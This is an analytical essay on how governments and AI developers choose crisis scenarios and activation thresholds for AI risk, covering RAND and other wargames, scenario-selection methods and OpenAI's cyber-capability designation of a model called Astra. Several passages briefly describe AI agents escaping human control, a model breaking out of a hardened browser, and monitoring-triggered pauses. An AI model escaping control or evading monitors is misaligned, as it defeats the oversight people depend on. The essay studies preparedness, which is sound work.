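RAND Europe worked with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, on a scenario for European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The ministers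 can put pressure on the developer, but doing so means admitting that the government 's support went to a company whose model became a problem. In the second turn, a rival open-weight model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards, so restricting FlowGPT no longer removes the threat.

| Scenario | Report | Trigger event | Games | Dates | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
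| Two Moonshots | Predd and colleagues | US intelligence reports a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months | 6 | Published October 2025; no dates of play in RAND's summary | None in RAND's summary |
| Viral Uplift | Shenk and colleagues | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic | 10 | Published April 2026; no dates of play in RAND's summary | None in RAND's summary |
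| Societal Warfare | RAND | A Chinese influence campaign exploits grievances about AI | 7 | Played June 2025 to April 2026 | To explore how adversaries could use public distrust of AI to destabilise the United States |
| FlowGPT | Shamir and colleagues | Criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | 3 | Published July 2026; no dates of play in RAND's summary | To help senior officials engage with emerging AI risks; no reason in RAND's summary for this event over others |

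Shamir and colleagues also based their exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. That is a reasonable way to keep a scenario within what experts consider possible, but such a broad report could support many trigger events. The reason for Societal Warfare is more specific because it identifies a threat, although it doesn't compare that threat with others RAND might have chosen.

The table does not show how many games RAND has played in total. RAND has also published findings from 17 games played in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026. The other reports may already cover some of these, so adding the counts together could count the same game twice. The published scenarios are also only some of those RAND has played. Girven lists economic disruption among the crises players have faced and mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise, neither of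 which appears in the table.

### Will policy wait for a crisis?

The series rests on a prediction about how the US government will behave. Smith and colleagues draw it from *Riding the Coming Wave*, a 2025 working paper by one of them, Joel Predd, on the need for AGI contingency plans. Because the effects of AGI could be enormous but their form is uncertain, the government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. US policy will more probably develop in response to crises and particular incidents. The government can still prepare for those by planning and by building the capabilities it would need.

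The step from uncertainty to crisis-driven policy is the weakest part of the argument. Some rules, such as requiring developers to test their most capable models or report serious incidents, work even if the government doesn't know whether a disaster will come from a virus or a botnet. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already asks developers to assess four broad kinds of risk. A defender of the premise could correctly reply that American politics differs from the EU's, but the argument would then depend much more on American politics than on uncertainty about AGI.

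Uncertainty also causes trouble for contingency plans. A plan for AI agents that seize factories relies on a guess about what form a crisis will take, as would a law aimed at such agents. The best reply is probably that an unused plan is little burden, whereas a law burdens everybody from the day it takes effect. This reply works well for a written playbook but less well for expensive equipment that is useful in only one kind of crisis.

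It is also unclear what counts as a crisis. In Two Moonshots, the emergency is an intelligence report and a company's request for help. If events like these count, much of ordinary policymaking is a response to crises, and the prediction becomes hard to disprove. Limiting the term to events like the attack in Robot Insurgency makes the prediction a much stronger claim that needs more evidence.

Some evidence comes from another game, *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several turns. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that governments in the games made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. The facilitators thought states would keep having to catch up with the last generation of AI unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in anticipating it. This supports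 Predd's premise only weakly. The structured version of the game from 2019 limited teams to two policy actions a turn, which may explain some of the slowness. Most players were not officials, and the people who reported the pattern had designed the game and decided what happened in it.

RAND's own games can't test the premise, because each one begins after prevention has failed or after nobody tried it. A better test would review every major federal decision on AI over several years and count how many were under way before an incident forced officials to act. It would have to include decisions that officials made quietly, since the ones that follow a scandal are easier to remember.

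The games could still be worthwhile if the premise that most policy will come from crises turned out to be wrong. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues more modestly that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans to events that "could impose themselves on decision-makers this decade", whether or not they expect much from AI, and should look for practical steps to take now. A government can follow that advice without believing the premise, just as Eastmere can rehearse a blackout without expecting blackouts to determine its whole maintenance budget.

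The premise most affects how much effort goes into prevention. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* argues that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. A government that can make policy that far ahead could presumably take some preventive measures too. Backcasting gives players a chance to suggest such measures, but RAND includes it in only some sessions, and it comes after two rounds of catastrophe in a two-hour session, which leaves little time for it.

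### Letting the players cause the crisis

*Intelligence Rising* starts with a race to build advanced AI, and crises arise from the players' own decisions. Its designers tested an unstructured version in 2017 and introduced the first full set of rules in 2019. The basic version has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Typical roles include the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu.

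In each turn, every team chooses its policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens when all the plans take effect at once. A "technology tree" shows which advances must come before others, and each team has a budget and scores for "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power". Policy actions are open-ended, so a state can propose a treaty, nationalise a company or try to steal a rival's model.

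Suppose Eastmere's managers wanted a game like this. One team would run the grid, and others would play its software supplier, the regulator and a criminal gang. The game would open on an ordinary Monday. In the second turn the supplier might cut its testing budget, and in the third Eastmere might postpone replacing some old passwords. If the gang got in during the fifth turn, the managers could trace the resulting blackout to choices they had watched each other make. In Eastmere's January script, by contrast, the attackers have already reached 14 substations, and the players have no part in how they got there.

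A crisis that grows out of play is more realistic mainly because it has a history, including broken promises and ignored warnings, that the players know because they were responsible for it. The history can also show where the crisis could have been prevented, which a game with a fixed opening leaves out. The players' choices are also somewhat realistic, because at least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed included experts in the field.

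The consequences of those choices are less well grounded. A single score for cyber power can't represent the state of a country's networks, and the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether an improvised plan works. Facilitators used different methods to decide whether a government could nationalise a company, or how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. RAND's designers can check every detail of an opening attack before the game starts, while facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* have to judge research policy, business strategy and great-power politics as the players wait.

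The designers also influence which crises can emerge. *Intelligence Rising* is about a race, and later versions give teams their own victory conditions, set conditions under which everybody loses, and include "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI written in advance. So it isn't very surprising that racing often ends badly in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams often formed national blocs and that the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner deploying its AI. This is a plausible warning about races, but weak evidence about how often real competition would lead to war, because the designers built the race into the game and wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

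Comparing one game with another is also difficult. The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Three facilitators ran them, helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record form for only 17 games, so much of the evidence depends on memory. They tried to reduce this problem by listing their lessons separately before a co-author who had not run any games led a session to combine them. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, and they acknowledge their reflections aren't independent. They also left out games with a "policy tree", a major addition to the rules in 2023, so the results describe the older design.

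RAND's short games are easier to compare because everybody starts with nearly the same event. They would be even easier to compare if RAND stopped revising the script between runs, but then any early mistakes would remain. Designers have to decide whether they are still developing the game or have begun using it to collect data.

Controlling when the trigger event happens matters most when the event is rare. Suppose an AI agent escapes human control in one free-play game out of five. Organisers would need about 50 games to watch ten groups deal with an escape, or around 230 hours at the average length of *Intelligence Rising*. Ten two-hour games with a fixed trigger event would take 20 hours. The free-play escapes would also happen at different times, to teams with different allies and resources, so it would be hard to tell which differences had affected the response.

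*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes Tsunami, RAND's own longer-range game about how the development and use of AGI could change relations between states. Players face the decisions of national leaders who are bringing AGI into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. The description includes no single opening disaster like the one in Los Angeles. RAND presents lessons about the game's design as well as about how nations might behave.

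A game like Tsunami suits a sponsor who wants to know how countries might get into a crisis. It is a poor test of whether a particular committee could handle a particular cyberattack, because the attack may never happen in play. To test that, the designers need to write the attack into the scenario, though they will then learn little about what might lead to it.

Designers could also use free play to find trigger events, then reuse those events unchanged in repeated games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of AI models or of the secrets behind them among the most common events in their games of *Intelligence Rising*. Neither Robot Insurgency nor any scenario in the table opens with such a theft. RAND could write a scenario that does and run it with ten groups of officials, keeping the stolen model and the suspects the same. Players had repeatedly produced this trigger themselves,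 but many of them worked or trained in AI policy and may have got the idea from the same reading as the scriptwriters.

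## Methods for choosing a set of scenarios

Adding the theft of an AI model to RAND's games would fill one gap in the series without showing how many others remain. To find the others, designers have to choose their scenarios as a set. They can cross two uncertainties to get four futures, combine a longer list of variables and discard the combinations that make no sense, rank risks by likelihood and impact, or run a computer model thousands of times to see where a plan fails. Ranking and modelling need numbers, which are scarce for AI. That may be why three recent projects on the future of AI all used grids of variables.

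### Two uncertainties, four futures

Designers list what they are unsure about and pick the two uncertainties that matter most and seem least connected. They give each one two extreme values and write a story for each of the four combinations. Eastmere Grid might pick the skill of attackers' AI and the speed at which Eastmere replaces its old control equipment. Its scenarios would range from weak attackers facing new equipment to strong attackers facing old equipment. Much of the method's appeal is probably that a board can remember four stories.

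The most common mistake is choosing the two uncertainties badly. Eastmere's four futures leave out a drought that shuts down hydroelectric plants, however much one would matter. The two uncertainties may also be connected. If attackers improve, Eastmere will probably hurry to replace its equipment, so strong attackers might face old equipment only briefly, yet the grid gives that future as much space as the other three.

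RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to eight futures by crossing the number of actors leading AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes.

| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
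| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

RAND's newsletter summary *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes a scenario called "The Corked Bottle," in which the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction. In another scenario, "Mushroom Cloud Computing," a war stops AGI development.

Pavel and colleagues drafted the futures from existing literature, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised them. They assumed throughout that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They included other variables, such as the relationship between AI companies and government, or whether AGI suits authoritarian regimes, only in futures where these seemed particularly important. Two futures can therefore differ in several ways that don't appear on the grid.

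The grid is also odd in that one of its two variables is a result. Pavel and colleagues say the scenarios are meant to show that the centralisation of AGI development is crucial in determining what happens to the balance of power. But every outcome appears once with a race and once with a single leader, so the grid would look the same if centralisation made no difference. They acknowledge that the two variables aren't fully independent and that the futures aren't predictions.

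The assumptions listed under each future are probably more useful than the grid. For example, the coalition of democracies leads only if AGI favours neither attackers nor defenders and the allies keep advanced chips from their rivals. A planner could treat both conditions as signposts.

The choice of outcomes also reflects who the scenarios are written for. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which AGI strengthens both the United States and its adversaries relative to everyone else. They merged it into the first two columns because one side usually gains more than the other. A planner in Brazil or Kenya would probably want a separate column for that outcome.

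### Combining more variables

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. Designers list the variables and the values each can take, form every combination, remove the self-contradictory ones, and choose a shortlist from the rest. If they publish their work, they also provide a record of everything they left out, which is an advantage over picking scenarios in conversation. The method tends to go wrong when designers remove combinations that are awkward or dull but possible.

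The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, invited about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry to a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) explains how the organisers chose what to discuss.

They used three variables. AI's capabilities could stall, reach a plateau, keep improving fast, accelerate to AGI, or grow exponentially to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People could either control the systems reliably or not. And the frontier could belong to many developers, to a few close rivals or to one. Multiplying five by two by three gives 30 combinations, from which the organisers took five scenarios:

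- AI Stall, with controllable AI not much better than today's
- Precarious Precipice, with advanced and mostly controllable AI that falls short of AGI
- Hypercompetition, with two or more controllable superintelligences
- Hyperpower, with a single controllable superintelligence
- Rogue ASI, with one or more superintelligences that nobody can control

The organisers fixed the year at 2030. They published a long list of variables that they mostly left out of the scenarios, including progress in robotics, the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, public attitudes, wars and pandemics. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that moving the date to 2027 or 2035 would only change how likely each level of capability is. That seems right for the technology but not for governments, because the date also changes how long they have to prepare. In 2025, a government would have had two years to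 prepare for a 2027 scenario, compared with five for one set in 2030.

They give a reason for each cut. They treated a plateau and fast progress as much the same because nobody living through a plateau could be confident that it would last. They skipped AGI because they expect superintelligence to follow it almost immediately. For less capable AI, they kept only the controllable versions, partly because such AI seems easier to control and partly because people adopt controllable systems more widely, which creates more opportunities for misuse. They consider controllable superintelligence highly unlikely but kept it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

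As a result, an AI system that nobody can control is the main subject of a scenario only if it is superintelligent. The lack of a scenario about a less capable system that nobody can control seems to be the most serious omission, although Precarious Precipice mentions accidents and some potential for loss of control. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents far short of superintelligence acted against real systems. A government would have a reasonable chance of stopping such agents, whereas Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would most likely be too late to stop a rogue superintelligence.

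The choice of scenarios can also affect the advice. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call an action "no regrets" if it would probably help in most or all scenarios. Three of their five scenarios involve superintelligence, so an action that helped only against superintelligence could qualify by a simple count. If only two of the five had involved superintelligence, the same action would not have qualified.

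The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, including automated AI research, an escalating race between the United States and China, and an international safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no variables produce 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude instead of assessing each combination separately. Each excluded pair rules out 128 combinations, which saves a lot of work but makes a mistaken exclusion more damaging.

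Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) grouped the surviving combinations into about ten types and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. They published the result in *Advanced AI* as five scenarios, some with more than one ending.

The Centre for Future Generations made at least one exclusion for a reason other than consistency. It dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, explaining that these weren't unlikely but that misuse was more relevant to policy. A reader of the finished scenarios could easily conclude that open-weight models lead to misuse, although the designers put that link there. The published code for this exclusion is also reversed, so anyone who reran the filter from it would delete the futures with misuse and keep the ones without.

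The team also ruled out a US-China race without automated AI research, on the debatable political assumption that AI wouldn't become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. But in Two Moonshots, one of RAND's Day After AGI scenarios, China commits $200 billion before anyone has AGI. This is close to the future the team excluded, and RAND evidently found it plausible enough to play six times.

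### Nine scenarios out of 81

Designers can choose combinations of scenario features by a rule rather than by taste. Suppose Eastmere wants to rehearse attacks and picks four variables with three values each. The actor is a criminal gang, a foreign state or an AI agent outside human control. The harm is a blackout, damaged equipment or stolen data. Attribution, or what investigators know about the culprit when the exercise opens, is confirmed, suspected or unknown. The warning time is none, one day or one month.

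There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, too many to rehearse. But Eastmere might reason that plans often fail when two conditions coincide, such as a blackout and an unknown attacker, and so aim to cover every pair of values. There are six ways to choose two of the four variables, and each gives nine pairs of values, for a total of 54. Each scenario contains six pairs, so nine scenarios can cover all 54 if no pair appears twice. The following nine scenarios cover them all. Statisticians call a table like this an orthogonal array.

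| Scenario | Actor | Harm | Attribution | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal gang | Blackout | Confirmed | None |
| 2 | Criminal gang | Damaged equipment | Suspected | One month |
| 3 | Criminal gang | Stolen data | Unknown | One day |
| 4 | Foreign state | Blackout | Suspected | One day |
| 5 | Foreign state | Damaged equipment | Unknown | None |
| 6 | Foreign state | Stolen data | Confirmed | One month |
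| 7 | AI agent | Blackout | Unknown | One month |
| 8 | AI agent | Damaged equipment | Confirmed | One day |
| 9 | AI agent | Stolen data | Suspected | None |

Fewer than nine would not be enough. The actors and harms alone make nine pairs, and a scenario can hold only one of those.

Scenario 1 is impossible because, if the attack comes without warning, investigators can't have confirmed who did it by the time the exercise opens. A claim of responsibility from the gang wouldn't count as confirmation. Eastmere can't delete the row, because five other pairs in it are possible and appear in no other row.

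Giving scenario 1 a day's warning keeps three of those pairs: a gang with a blackout, a gang with confirmed attribution, and a blackout with confirmed attribution. But the set then has no gang attack without warning and no blackout without warning. To restore those two pairs, Eastmere has to add a tenth scenario, in which a gang causes a blackout without warning and nobody knows who is responsible. Ten is then the smallest number of scenarios that covers all 53 possible pairs.

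The table is easier to repair if every pair of values is possible and only the combination of all four values in scenario 1 is impossible. Eastmere could then swap "none" and "one day" throughout the table and still cover every pair with nine scenarios.

A set that covers every pair can still include unlikely or unimportant scenarios and leave out important ones. An AI agent that steals customer data without warning gets as much of Eastmere's time as a state that causes a blackout. The event that might worry Eastmere most, a state causing a blackout without warning, isn't in the table, because the only blackout caused by a state, scenario 4, comes with a day's notice. The nine scenarios contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, so if a plan fails only when three particular conditions coincide, the set will probably miss the failure. Eastmere should probably use the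 table to find gaps, then add the scenarios it has good reason to fear.

### Ranking by likelihood and impact

National risk registers, such as Britain's, rank possible emergencies by likelihood and harm. For each emergency, officials write a "reasonable worst case", a version that is severe but still plausible, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They plot these estimates on a grid to set priorities, and can use the reasonable worst cases as planning scenarios, as Britain did for pandemic influenza.

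The ranking can depend heavily on how severe a version of each threat the officials choose. Suppose Eastmere thinks a cyberattack that disables fourteen substations has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $500 million, for an expected loss of $5 million a year. A cyberattack on three substations has a 10% chance and would cost $30 million, for an expected loss of $3 million. A bad heatwave has a 20% chance and would cost $20 million, for an expected loss of $4 million. Cyberattacks rank above heatwaves if Eastmere writes up the larger attack and below them if it writes up the smaller one, even though the actual danger is the same.

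A register also tends to list emergencies separately, so it may omit combinations such as a modest cyberattack during a heatwave, which could be worse than a severe cyberattack or a severe heatwave alone.

The likelihood of an AI scenario is hard to estimate without a long record of similar events, and experts may fall back on what feels familiar. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that "there is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable," and they chose their eight futures for impact rather than likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to have plans.

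Both arguments are good reasons to keep an extreme scenario on the list, but neither helps a designer decide when to stop adding more. A designer with room for five scenarios has to leave out some catastrophes, and will probably choose which ones using a rough idea of likelihood, even if it is never written down. Cass-Beggs and da Mota did this openly when they kept weaker AI controllable partly because control seemed more feasible. Others could challenge such judgements more easily if designers published rough likelihood ranges.

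### Finding where a plan fails

In scenario discovery, analysts start with a plan and search for the events that would make it fail. They need a model of how the plan works, a range for each uncertain input, and a definition of failure. They run the model over hundreds or thousands of futures, varying all the inputs together. An algorithm then looks for simple conditions that most of the failures have in common, and those conditions become the scenarios.

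Paul Davis describes the method in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012), a review for RAND. In one of his examples, analysts tested a water-management strategy and found that 75% of its failures occurred under two sets of conditions. In the first, the population grew rapidly and people voluntarily saved little water. In the second, growth was slow and people voluntarily saved plenty, so the strategy was expensive and unnecessary. People looking for a disaster to rehearse might well have thought of a water shortage, but they would probably have been slower to think of unnecessary spending.

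Two measures help judge the conditions the algorithm finds. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the described conditions. Density is the share of cases inside those conditions that are failures.

Suppose Eastmere runs its winter emergency plan through 1,000 simulated futures, and the plan fails in 200. Fewer than 30 repair crews are available in 250 of the futures, and the plan fails in 150 of those. The condition "fewer than 30 crews" therefore has a coverage of 75% (150 of the 200 failures) and a density of 60% (150 of the 250 futures that meet the condition). Adding "and colder than −10°C" narrows the condition to 100 futures, and the plan fails in 90 of them. This raises density to 90% but lowers coverage to 45%.

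Both measures are needed to judge a description. One that includes all 1,000 futures has perfect coverage but only 20% density, so it doesn't help explain what causes the failures. A description that fits only a single failed future has perfect density but covers just 0.5% of the failures. The 75% in the water example is coverage, and it would be the same whether the strategy failed in nearly every future inside the two regions or in only half of them.

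Eastmere might prefer the narrower condition for an exercise because it would strain the plan almost every time. But Eastmere would then need other scenarios to cover the 110 failures that happen outside that condition.

Density depends on the ranges the analysts chose and how they sampled from them, so a density of 90% doesn't mean that the plan has a 90% chance of failing in the next cold winter. The model itself is the more basic weakness. Davis distinguishes uncertainty about the inputs from uncertainty about the model, including what it leaves out and which causes it assumes. If Eastmere's model doesn't include attackers, running it more times won't reveal a cyberattack.

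Davis also describes a way to turn the results into a "spanning set", a few test scenarios chosen so that a plan that passes them all is likely to cope with whatever happens. In one study of rapid, long-range strikes with conventional weapons, analysts found three difficulties, each of which could then have its own test: responding in time, finding mobile targets and destroying deeply buried ones. They identified these through imaginative analysis, history and games with human players, so the method still requires judgement. Davis warns analysts not to narrow the possibilities by following conventional wisdom or trying to avoid controversy.

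Eastmere could use scenario discovery fairly well because engineers know how power grids behave. It might find the combination of heatwave and modest cyberattack that a risk register would leave out. Applying the method to RAND's eight futures would be much harder. Analysts would need a model of how AGI changes the power of states, and the results would mostly reflect the guesses they built into it.

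### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write scenarios faster than people can play them. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, an early system for generating and playing scenarios. Its models can turn a short prompt into an opening situation, suggest the roles, write later plot developments, play the characters and decide what happens. Snow Globe took under a minute to run a tabletop exercise about an AI incident that might take a small group 20 minutes. It used a model small enough to run on a gaming laptop, and models have improved greatly since.

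Hogan and Brennen also tested whether the characters' personalities affected the outcome of a game about two invented countries that both want the same province. When both leaders put peace first, 1 of 20 runs ended in armed conflict. With one hawkish leader, 4 of 20 did, and with two, 14 of 20 did. But all 60 runs began with the same dispute, and the researchers had written the personalities, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could come up with a range of scenarios.

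Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes, hopes to use AI to run 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames over a wider range of scenarios. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes its tool, grim, which people use through a messaging app. One model lists possible results of a player's action and picks among them according to their estimated chances, and another works the result into the story. Sentinel argues that models have less rigid expectations than people, don't get tired, and are easier to prompt for something strange. This is plausible, but Sentinel offers no measurement of how varied the scenarios are.

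Using a model to write many scenarios could still help. Suppose human designers come up with a certain kind of crisis once in every 1,000 scenarios, and a model produces it only once in every 10,000. If the designers write 10 scenarios, they have about a 1% chance of including it. If the model writes 1,000, the chance is about 10%. This advantage disappears if the model never produces that kind of crisis, and someone also has to notice the one useful scenario among the 1,000.

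In Anthropic's Petri, a more recent tool, a researcher typically writes the seed instruction, so the model adds variety mainly within situations that a person has already thought of.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving a language model and a group of experienced planners the same brief and collecting 100 scenarios from each. People who didn't know who or what had written each scenario would sort them by actor, harm, attribution and warning time, then count how many of the 54 pairs each collection contained. If the model's 100 scenarios contained only 25 pairs, they would be less varied on this measure than the nine rows of Eastmere's table. The researchers should also record any scenario that didn't fit the four variables, since repeated cases from the model might reveal something the planners had missed.

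Eastmere doesn't have to wait for the result. It could use the table for variety by giving a model the ten possible rows and asking it to write a full script for each, with names, times and messages from the control room.

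## Choosing the conditions that activate a plan

Eastmere's ten scripts would give its controllers plenty to rehearse, but no facilitator will tell them when a real attack has begun. They need a condition that activates the plan, and their current one, low reserves, was not met during the attack in the January script. Suppose two managers each propose another condition.

The first manager wants Eastmere to start its cyber plan "in the event of a serious AI-enabled attack". The second suggests that if three or more substations stop responding to remote commands within ten minutes, the shift supervisor should cut off remote control everywhere and send crews to operate the substations by hand.

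The second proposal is much more usable. Controllers can see within minutes that substations have stopped responding, whereas investigators might need weeks to establish that an attacker used AI. The supervisor is responsible for watching the screens and knows what to do next. A manager who dreads the cost could argue at length about whether an attack is "serious", but not about whether three substations have stopped responding.

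A precise number is still easy to change. After an expensive false alarm, someone will suggest raising the threshold from three substations to six. That may be sensible if the telephone company's maintenance keeps cutting off three at a time. But Eastmere should probably leave that decision to someone whose budget doesn't pay for the crews, and forbid any change during an alert.

Eastmere can test the condition on its ten scripts. The condition would probably miss the three that involve stolen data, because the substations would keep working. Every script contains an attack, so Eastmere needs its ordinary logs from the past few years to find out how often the condition would start the plan when there is no attack.

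### When acting is worth the cost

The cost-loss rule is a way to decide how likely an event must be before it makes sense to act. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting avoids if the event happens, and *p* the probability of the event. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and avoids an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*.

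Suppose criminals may be about to use a widely used AI agent to attack banks, and a government can suspend the agent for a week. Suspension would cost $2 billion and, if the attack is coming, prevent a $50 billion loss. The threshold for suspending the agent is therefore a 4% probability of attack (2/50). These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

Before any warning, the government puts the chance of an attack in a given week at 0.5%, which is too low to act on. Its monitoring system gives a warning 90% of the time when an attack is coming and 5% of the time when none is. Over 10,000 weeks, the system would give warnings before 45 of the 50 attacks and about 498 false alarms in the other 9,950 weeks. An attack would therefore follow 45 of 543 warnings, or about 8.3%, and the government should act. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, there would be 1,990 false alarms, an attack would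 follow only 2.2% of warnings, and the government should leave the agent running.

If an event has a prior probability *p*, and a warning has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the probability of the event after a warning is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Small changes to these inputs can reverse the decision about whether to activate the plan.

| Prior probability | Warning | False-alarm rate | Probability after warning | Suspend the agent? |
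|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | One | 5% | 8.3% | Yes |
| 0.5% | One | 20% | 2.2% | No |
| 1% | One | 20% | 4.3% | Yes |
| 0.5% | Two, from independent systems | 20% | 9.2% | Yes |

In the third row, the decision to suspend the agent depends on whether the prior is 0.5% or 1%. Nobody can tell those apart for an event that has never happened, so the formula can't settle a disagreement about the decision. The fourth row is more encouraging, because adding a second monitoring system may be easier than improving the estimate of the prior, though it helps only if the two systems don't make the same mistakes.

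Even with the better warning system, about eleven in twelve suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary. The government would still be right to order them, but after the fourth or fifth, officials would probably face pressure to weaken the condition.

*L* includes only the loss that acting avoids, which shrinks if criminals can switch to a rival model, as in the FlowGPT scenario. If suspension avoided only $20 billion, the threshold would rise to 10%, and a probability of 8.3% would no longer justify suspension. Cheaper actions have their own thresholds. Extra monitoring that costs $100 million and avoids $10 billion in losses is worthwhile when the probability is above 1%, so the government should order it even after the poor warning. A good plan may therefore need several activation conditions for one danger, so that cheaper actions start first.

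The threshold under this rule also depends on who applies it. Suppose a company would lose $2 billion by suspending its product but would pay for only $10 billion of the $50 billion in damage. Its threshold would be 20%, so it could follow the rule honestly and still act too late for everyone else.

### OpenAI's Critical level

AI developers usually set their own conditions for activating a plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the developer can put the right safeguards in place.

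OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

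OpenAI derived this condition from a threat model in which someone acting alone hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. The threshold is the ability that would make this possible. The threat model is a kind of scenario, but OpenAI's framework doesn't mention an exercise in which people rehearsed reaching the threshold.

The framework sets thresholds only for risks that meet five tests, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the relevant capability. This makes the conditions more likely to be usable, but it leaves some dangers without a threshold because nobody knows how to measure them well. A model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, for example, is in a separate category for further research.

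On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding and the company's response the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

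"Cannot rule out" is much easier to meet than "has reached", and the cost-loss rule supports using it for the first steps. Isolating a model's test environment costs less than abandoning the model, so it makes sense at a lower probability. OpenAI had used a similar approach at the lower threshold, saying in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

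OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and used two that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. Along with the designation, OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, and other defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

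OpenAI had already decided that development could continue by the time it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it announced no new halt. In the same post, it said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted a large training run four days earlier, although it was still holding back some smaller ones.

The August finding may have prompted the pause that the framework was meant to trigger, leaving little work to stop by the time of the formal designation. Or OpenAI, which judges its own models, may have waited to confirm the bad news until doing so no longer required a halt. The first explanation seems more likely to me, since OpenAI published the August finding within a day and paused work because of it. But the framework has a weakness if it allows such a delay, even if none happened in this case.

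Everyone who decides works for OpenAI or sits on its board. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders may test a model, but only if OpenAI thinks it is warranted.

The standard for adequate safeguards is also unclear. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but the September post gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell what score would have prevented Astra's release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the framework has too little detail about the level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

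### A pause after 30 minutes

OpenAI's most usable activation condition applies to individual alerts during training and testing, because it specifies who responds, how long they have, and what they do if they are still unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

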